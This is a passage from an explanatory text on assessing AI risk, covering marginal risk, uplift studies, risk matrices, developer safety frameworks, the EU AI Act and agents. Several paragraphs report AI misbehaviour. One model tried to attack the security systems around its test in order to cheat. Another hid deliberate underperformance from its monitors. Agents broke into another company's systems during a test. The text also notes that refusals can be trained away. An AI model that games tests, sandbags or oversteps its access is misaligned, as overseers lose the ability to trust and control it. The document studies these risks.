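Another proposal is to put the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) and called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". The duty then depends on what each party could have done to prevent the harm, rather than on what a company could have imagined.

For the clinic, the yearly costs might look like this (the figures are invented):

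| Misuse | Supplier's best safeguard | Clinic's best safeguard | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor uses the software on children's notes | Block patients under 18: £20 | Train and remind staff: £300 | Supplier |
| Temporary doctors share one login | Add fingerprint readers: £400 | Give each doctor a login: £30 | Clinic |
| A clerk looks up a former partner | Record who opens each file: £40 | Check the records monthly: £200 | Both |

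The clerk's case shows why the duty can't always rest with one party. The supplier has to build the log before the clinic can check it, and the log won't deter the clerk for long if nobody checks it.

The comparison should include the burden on honest users, which makes email scanners a less burdensome defence against phishing than a model that refuses to write ordinary work emails. xAI could clearly have prevented the Grok pictures most easily, because it could block such edits for everyone at once.

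The principle is harder to apply to *Raine*, because how easily each party could prevent harm depended partly on OpenAI's own choices. Parents can often help a child in distress more effectively than a software company can, but only if they know about the distress. After the suit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about possible distress. Such tools let parents do more, so a court that applied the principle should also ask who could most easily have supplied the missing information.

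Courts would often have to guess at these costs, and the person who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost may be an anonymous user with no money. The principle is therefore better for deciding who should install a safeguard than for guaranteeing that a victim is compensated.

An assessor can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop looking. The clinic's list should include any misuse that people have already carried out with a similar product, because it would be hard to call unforeseeable afterwards. It should also include any misuse that an ordinary member of staff could carry out in an afternoon, without special skill, for a reason the assessor can name. The search can end when another hour of looking finds only new routes to harms that existing safeguards would stop, although a harm that could kill many people justifies a longer search. The assessor should then record where the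 search stopped, for example "We reviewed 40 incidents at other clinics up to 3 March and left out attacks that need physical access to the server", so that a colleague or a court can see what the clinic considered and where it might have been wrong.

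## Estimating likelihood, severity and added risk

To decide which harms deserve the clinic's money, the assessor has to estimate how often each one would happen and how bad it would be. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. An assessor can calculate this by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding the results.

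### A calculation for one clinic

The figures in this example are invented. A clinic receives 1,000 messages a day from patients and uses a model to sort them into urgent and routine. About 2% of them, or 20 a day, are urgent, and the model files 3% of those as routine. It therefore misses 0.6 urgent messages a day.

If a nurse reads every message and catches 95% of the model's misses, the clinic misses only 0.03 urgent messages a day, compared with 0.6 if nobody checks. Now suppose that 30% of both urgent and routine messages come from patients writing in a second language, and that the model misses 12% of the urgent messages from these patients.

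| Setting | Calculation | Urgent messages lost per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse reads everything | 20 × 3% × 5% | 0.03 | 11 |
| No second reader | 20 × 3% | 0.6 | 219 |
| No second reader, 30% in a second language | (14 × 3%) + (6 × 12%) | 1.14 | 416 |

In the last row, second-language patients send 30% of the urgent messages but account for 63% of the losses. The average miss rate of 5.7% is too low for them and too high for the other patients.

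The nurse's 95% catch rate is the number most worth checking. If she catches only 90%, the losses double. She may also miss the same messages as the model. For example, both could classify "Chest a bit tight since I did the garden" as routine. She will probably do better on messages in general than on those the model missed, so the multiplication in the first row is valid only if somebody measured her catch rate on the missed messages.

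The model's 3% miss rate is also an estimate. Suppose it comes from a test on 200 urgent messages, of which the model missed six. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%, so without a second reader the clinic might miss between 0.2 and 1.2 urgent messages a day. To halve that range, the clinic would need to test the model on about four times as many urgent messages, or roughly 40 days' worth.

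Finally, the clinic needs to estimate severity. Most lost messages cause no harm because the patient calls again the next day. If one in 50 leads to lasting injury, lost messages would injure one patient every four or five years with the nurse in place, and more than four patients a year without her. The practice manager can compare those numbers with the nurse's salary.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

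Subtracting a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, from 100% can give a badly misleading failure rate. At the clinic, a program that filed every message as routine would be 98% accurate and would miss every urgent one.

A benchmark score predicts failures in use only if the test questions resemble real users' questions in content, relative frequency and clarity of wording. Even then, it doesn't account for how the person using the model, such as a nurse, responds to its answers. Benchmark scores are even less predictive of harm from misuse. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that fixed tests can't capture harm that develops over a long exchange between a person and a model. Red-team exercises usually end as soon as harmful text appears, so they don't show whether a user could have done anything with it.

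Whether an AI is reliable enough can also depend on who is using it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks, in human-expert time, that an AI can complete with 50% or 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An attacker who can retry for a few pence may be content with a tool that fails half the time, whereas a hospital would not accept a drug calculator that failed one time in five.

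### The risk a system adds

Deliberate misuse differs from a mistake made by a clinical model because people were usually committing the crime already. The assessor therefore estimates marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what people could already do without it.

In another invented example, fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year on a bank's customers before a new AI writing tool appears, and 2% succeed, for a total of 200 frauds. After the tool appears, they make 15,000 attempts a year and 3% succeed, for a total of 450. Of the 250 extra frauds, 100 come from the higher success rate on the original 10,000 attempts, and 150 come from the 5,000 additional attempts, 3% of which succeed.

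This split is partly arbitrary. At the old success rate, the additional attempts would have produced only 100 frauds, and the remaining 50 happen because both numbers rose together. The split is still useful because the remedies differ. Teaching customers to recognise better-written messages lowers the success rate, while limits on bulk accounts and bulk email reduce the number of attempts.

A researcher can measure the success rate fairly well by sending test messages to volunteers. The number of attempts is mostly a guess, because people delete suspicious messages without telling anyone. The result depends heavily on that guess:

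| Attempts after the tool appears | Successful frauds at 3% | Added by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 100 |
| 12,000 | 360 | 160 |
| 15,000 | 450 | 250 |
| 20,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 30,000 | 900 | 700 |

An assessor who can't narrow the estimate of attempts any further should report "between 100 and 700 extra frauds a year". That range assumes the success rate stays at 3%, but the rate might fall if customers receive so many fraudulent messages that they stop trusting any of them.

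*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same sequence for much larger risks. The researchers first estimate each step of a scenario as it would be without language models, relying heavily on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. They then estimate the same steps with AI and take the difference.

That difference should be stated as an absolute number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 125% rise in fraud at a bank could mean an increase from 200 frauds to 450, or from four to nine.

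### The six-step framework

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. For each kind of misuse, the assessor goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
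2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The first step is threat modelling, and people tend to skip the next two. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be correct, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had increased the risk. The gaps also explained some of the disagreement over open models, since researchers who seemed to disagree had often addressed different steps of the framework.

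They worked through two cases themselves. In the first, an attacker uses a model to find flaws in software automatically. The researchers judged the marginal risk low because they knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model this way successfully, other programs for this had long been available to attackers, and defenders could run the same tools on their own software.

The second case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Here too the crime was old. People had used Photoshop for it, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images. But open models could learn a particular person's likeness, ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and removed the need for skill. Their guardrails were easy to remove, and there had already been victims. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak.

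The first verdict has held up poorly. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. The NCSC reported that by autumn 2026 criminals were using cheap open models to break into organisations. Still, because the framework required the researchers to write down their assumptions, readers can see which ones to check again.

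They also say that the framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model, so it can't settle whether to release one, and that it covers only kinds of misuse somebody has already thought of.

### The baseline moves

An assessor has to choose what to compare a model with to estimate how much risk it adds, and that choice can determine the result. A developer might compare its new model with a world that has only 2023 technology, with its own previous model, or with whatever its competitors sell today.

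Suppose a new model appears every few months, and each adds 8% to the number of successful frauds. Each release looks tolerable compared with the one before it, but after ten releases the bank's 200 frauds have become about 430. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use, so the numbers in two companies' reports may measure different things.

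Comparison with competitors is the most contentious choice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. Some of those frameworks let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI, for instance, allowed itself to do this where it would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and promised to stay more protective than the rival and to announce the change.

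This reasoning has some merit, because if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's strict safeguards may only inconvenience its honest customers. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can tell whether the same help is available elsewhere. It would have to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, when developers struggle to measure their own. Some risks also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot with ten million users gives dangerous advice to people in distress, and a rival with 100 million users relaxes its safeguards to match, eleven times as many people now use a chatbot with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

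The forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept more bluntly, comparing AI developers to a laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A commenter suggested that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. A reply gave the counterexample of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Together they make a disaster 99.2% likely, and if one of them stops, the likelihood falls only to 96%. Each can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about three percentage points while being 80% likely to cause a disaster itself.

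This is a good objection to using marginal risk as an excuse, but it is much weaker against using it as a measurement. The bank still needs to know how much fraud the writing tool added, to judge whether restricting the tool would help. It also needs to know the total, because 450 frauds may call for new defences whoever is to blame. A developer should report both figures and measure the added risk against a fixed, dated baseline as well as against the present. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise advises against comparing a new model with every model already available, because some unsafe ones are in wide circulation.

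### Uplift studies

Uplift studies try to measure directly how much AI adds to what people can already do. Researchers give one group access to AI and another only conventional tools, then compare how well they do the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything. They express the result as the ratio of the performance of people with AI to that of people without it. The ratio is infinite if people without AI can't do the task at all, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made an incapable person capable.

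*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks chosen as safe stand-ins for the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without.

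That is four people against five, which shows very little either way. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The partial results favour AI. People with AI got further through the procedures, and 68.8% of them managed to grow cells, against 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

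In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill. Some readers had concluded that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach, but the wrong advice was another cause. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

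AI already helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The groups were small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 the programming ones. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement made the results worse.

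AISI found an effect of similar size. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone. This finding is compatible with the laboratory trial because writing a plan and carrying it out are different tasks. An assessor who treated the fivefold figure as the increase in successful attacks would assume that nothing can go wrong after the plan is written.

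In computer security, one study's results went out of date within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the people used AI. Most differences between the two groups were too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training.

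Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges to newer AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The first study appeared on 28 May 2026 and the second four weeks later, so a plan based on the first result alone would have been badly out of date almost immediately.

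Agents can still fail to break into a network. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes an experiment with 40 penetration testers, people whom companies pay to break into their systems. Half of the testers could use Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. When the researchers set the same AI to work alone on the same network with the same budget, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. The network and the model both differed from those in the earlier study, so the two results don't conflict.

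### What these studies leave out about real attackers

A volunteer paid by the hour differs from an attacker mainly in motive, and has less reason to keep trying after repeated failures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests a rule of thumb for choosing a group size that accounts for this difference. If an attacker has a 2% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should have about 50 people, the inverse of 2%. The paper also notes that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit.

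Study conditions can make the task harder or easier than it would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues barred participants from asking anyone for help or studying at home, both of which an attacker could do. But they also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials, a step that might stop an attacker at the start. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

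Safeguards also differ between trials. The laboratory trial removed the models' filters, whereas half of the participants with AI in the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues had a model refuse a request. The laboratory trial therefore comes closer to showing what someone could do with an unprotected model, and the cyber trial what a customer could do with a commercial one. The simulated targets in the cyber trial also didn't respond to the attack, whereas a real company might notice the break-in and disconnect the machine, perhaps using AI of its own.

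Another problem is that uplift studies measure average effects. If a thousand people want to cause a disaster, the risk depends much more on whether AI helps the few who were already close to succeeding than on whether it helps the typical person, and a trial of 150 novices is unlikely to include anyone like those few. Uplift studies also can't measure how many people will try. In the fraud example, a perfect study would establish the rise from 2% to 3%, but the assessor would still have to guess at every row of the second table.

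### Risk matrices

When numbers are this uncertain, many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor puts each harm in a cell, and the cell's colour or score sets the harm's priority. A team can fill in a matrix in an afternoon, and people who wouldn't agree on "0.4% a year" may agree on "unlikely".

Because the bands are wide, a matrix can give very different risks the same score. Suppose a matrix gives one point for a yearly likelihood below 1% and two for one between 1% and 10%. It also gives one point for a loss below £100,000 and two for a larger one, then multiplies the points. A 9% chance of losing £90,000 scores two, and so does a 0.9% chance of losing £9 million. The two risks get the same priority, although the expected loss from the second is £81,000, ten times the £8,100 from the first.

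Scales for catastrophes need even wider bands. On the five-level scale Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, "substantial" physical harm meant between one and 99 casualties. "Severe" harm ran up to a million deaths, so an accident that killed 200 people would get the same rating as one that killed 900,000.

A risk matrix is good enough to separate obvious priorities from trivial worries. When a risk falls near the boundary between two ratings, the assessor should write the estimated range next to the colour and define the grid's likelihood and severity terms in numbers. Otherwise two people can agree that a harm is "unlikely" when one means once a year and the other means once a century.

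Older industries go further and set a limit on risk in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats an annual risk of death per plant above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds as a proxy for such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all scored below 25%.

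### Asking experts

Assessors can't count frequencies for harms that have never happened, so they have to ask people for their judgement. In a Delphi panel that Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025, 272 experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity for AI risks in their own field. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

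The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5% (interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities. The panel thought practical, affordable precautions would cut that to about 12%, but would not bring any risk below 5%.

These numbers are easy to misread. The interval measures how much the average might have moved with a different selection of experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. Combining the risks would also be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but the panel never estimated that figure, and Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. The definition of catastrophe also matters, because experts may have had in mind either a $100 billion loss or a million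 deaths, and the loss is a far lower threshold. Forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35%.

Forecasts of the laboratory trial's results provide some direct evidence of how well experts predict such outcomes. Before the trial ended, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The experts overestimated both groups and expected a large gap, but the trial found none. This is one question about one trial, but events a few weeks away under known conditions should be much easier to predict than a global catastrophe within five years.

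The panel is therefore more useful for deciding where to look first than for filling in a calculation. An assessor who does need a number from an expert can at least ask for the evidence behind it, and for low and high figures as well as a best guess. It also helps to check that reviewers are reading the estimates carefully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes such a check on one of its cybersecurity experts, who had twelve probabilities to estimate. The researchers falsified three of them, along with the written reasons, before sending them to him. A test on one person proves little, but the clinic could easily do something similar. Before the practice manager signs off the estimates for the message sorter, somebody could change the nurse's catch rate from 95% to 99.5% and see whether the manager asks where the number came from.

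## Assessing general-purpose models before their uses are known

The clinic could estimate its risk because it knew how many messages arrived each day and who read them, but the company that trained the underlying model knows neither. Its customers may include the clinic, a shipping line, a million students and some fraudsters, and it has to decide whether to release the model before most of their products exist.

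Attackers don't use a model in typical ways, so the company can't rely on guessing the mix of uses and averaging the harm over them. Developers of the most capable models therefore choose a few harms so severe that one case would be a disaster, and test whether anyone could cause them with the model's help. Only for those harms do they aim for the most demanding of the three meanings of "safe" described earlier, safe in every setting.

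### Putting a ceiling on the worst case

The deployment setting doesn't matter for a harm if every route to it depends on a task that the model can't do with any prompts, tools or extra training. Showing this would let assessors bound the harm across millions of uses without listing them.

Testing establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do, but the developer needs an upper bound.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. Testers who try 50 times have about a 60% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Running more tests helps, but the developer should also leave a safety margin and act while the model still seems unable to do the task.

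### The developers' method

Developers begin by choosing which harms to assess. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These criteria keep the list short, but they exclude slow harms, such as a council gradually losing the ability to read its letters. They can also exclude a serious danger because nobody has worked out how to measure it.

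Next, developers set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. The table shows them beside OpenAI's Critical threshold for computer security:

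| Developer | Ability | Setting that the threshold assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree |
| Anthropic | Replacing scarce experts in developing new ones | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, in a world that otherwise has only the AI of 2023 |
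| Anthropic | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | An organisation that relies heavily on the AI and gives it access to sensitive assets |
| Anthropic | Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams | For now, AI research |
| OpenAI | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on them | Nobody guides the individual steps |

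Each threshold in the right-hand column brings back context through a short scenario, and changing the scenario can change the result. For example, a model might help a team of chemists but be useless to a student. Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds because a change in usage can be enough to cross one. A company could cross the sabotage threshold without altering its model, by giving the model access to more of its systems and checking its work less.

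The research threshold depends even less on a single model. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If a measure of AI development normally grows 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold each year at the doubled rate, because the growth compounds.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two judgements are compatible because the later one was about the company's future rather than that model.

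After setting thresholds, developers test models with strong prompting and tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 severe flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

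Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. This kind of conclusion is easier to defend because a few successes are enough to prove that a model has an ability.

OpenAI planned safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more requests, added classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests or replies), and initially limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. In tests designed to get past the models' refusals, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, leaving about one in twelve for Astra's other safeguards to stop.

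To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

The final step is a decision by the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. They also need approval from the board and a separate trust if their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

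These decisions leave a lot to judgement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, promised a pause if the company couldn't add adequate safeguards in time. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone. Outsiders therefore have fewer firm promises to hold it to. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace.

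### When the ceiling doesn't hold

Weak testing is the most obvious way for the ceiling to fail. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access.

A model could also do badly in a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted, but it does mean that a low score is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise says that its analysis is limited because Anthropic's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

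Even people with good access can disagree about which side of a threshold a model is on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, used extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

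Later training can also enable a model to do more than testing suggested. If a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can train away its refusals or teach it a specialised skill. A test of the original model with its refusals intact then shows very little about what people will be running a month later. Testers have to do this extra training themselves and guess how much effort an attacker would put into it.

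New tools can make a model more capable without changing its parameters. A model that gives muddled laboratory advice might do much better once somebody connects it to software that checks each step. Attackers can also split a task between models, giving a strong, well-protected model only the parts that are hard but look innocent.

A developer's result therefore needs conditions and a date, like the entries in the clinic's risk map. For example, a developer could write, "By 3 March, four experts had not got the model to break into this network, given 200 hours, a code debugger and freedom to retrain it." A customer could then see what would make the result out of date.

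### The European rules and the supply chain

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. The Act, as adopted, presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations has "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce systemic risks from their development, release and use. They must report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

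In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how providers can meet these duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on advanced AI.

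The Code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers manipulation, so a developer that signs the Code must assess more than such a list covers. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios and tests the model with at least the prompting and tools a realistic misuser would have. It also considers how the model will be used, including how many people will use it, what they can connect to it and how closely anyone will supervise it.

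A developer can't supply all these facts. It knows what its testers tried and which users and checks they assumed. The company that builds a product knows the product's instructions, filters and tools. The clinic knows its patients, and whether anybody reads the output before acting on it. But under the Act, information flows mostly from the developer to its customers, so if the clinic's supplier connects the model to the prescription records, the developer may never find out.

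A developer that hosts its model can partly close this gap by observing how customers use it and asking about unusual patterns, but a developer that releases the parameters can't. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so it may not trigger a new assessment even though it is the modification that most needs one.

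### The case for starting with the model

Supporters of assessing the model first can point out that some releases are irreversible. A clinic that finds its software is dangerous can switch it off the same day, but a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the developer waited to see how people used the model before assessing it, it would discover a mistake too late to correct it.

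They can also point out that a single deployment can be enough to cause severe harm. Suppose companies and individuals deploy a model in ten million places, and each deployment has a one in 100 million chance per year of enabling a disaster. Every deployer could honestly report a negligible risk, but together the deployments would have nearly a one in ten chance of enabling at least one disaster each year. Even perfect assessments of each deployment would not reveal this combined risk unless somebody added them up, and the developer is in the best position to do so.

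The third argument is that danger can arise before there is a product to assess. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The weaknesses had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics.

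At that point the models had no customers, and nobody had written an intended purpose for a product built on them. Yet the test results alone, or a stolen copy of either model, could have helped a criminal or a hostile government. Testing this early gave defenders time. Both companies reported their findings to the US government and moved the change to their own cryptography up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

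This is a convincing case for assessing early but a weaker one for ignoring the setting, because a laboratory is also a setting, with users, tools, network connections and people assigned to monitor the model. The same model is more dangerous if 2,000 employees can use it without filters than if twelve can. Anthropic and OpenAI accordingly restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to the models their own staff use, as well as to their commercial ones.

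OpenAI and Anthropic already treat internal use as a source of risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. In its Risk Report, Anthropic judges that models that behave badly only in some contexts, or in ways the company already knows about, are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through Anthropic's own use. Internal use is worrying partly because a model working inside an AI company could influence how the company trains and tests its next model.

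OpenAI learned this from an accident in summer 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training while it improved its isolation and monitoring. The company also promised to revise its framework to better reflect "the environments in which [its models] operate". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing framework dates to 2023.

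The argument from one bad setting is also limited because testers can only recreate a setting that someone has imagined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the products around them. Thresholds were also not designed to catch errors like those of the clinic's message sorter, so a model can stay below every threshold and still mark a message about a heart attack as routine.

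The argument about released parameters is the hardest to answer. Monitoring can't make up for a bad decision to release them, so the developer has to test in advance for what the worst plausible user could do. A developer that hosts its model can release it to a few customers first, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. It still needs the tests, but it doesn't have to settle every question before the first release.

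### Agents and connected systems

Agents make it harder to separate the model from its setting, because they choose which tools to use as they go. Suppose the clinic asks an agent to reduce missed appointments. The agent reads the appointment list, finds patients who often miss appointments, looks up their phone numbers and sends each a reminder naming the department. The clinic has permitted each step, and a test that judged the steps separately would pass them all. But one patient shares a phone with her violent husband, who learns from the reminder that she has an appointment in the sexual health department.

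Testers can't try every sequence of actions either. An agent that chooses one of ten tools at each of six steps can follow a million different sequences, before anyone varies the patient or the instructions. More steps also give a persistent agent more opportunities to do something unwanted, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. Newer models and better oversight improved the results considerably. The same system then ran at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is only one case, and the losses were trivial, but the agent's success in one office was poor evidence of how it would cope with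 customers in another.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act fits agents badly. The Act rests on the assumptions that people can draw a clear boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. An agent that finds and uses a new online service halfway through a task undermines all three.

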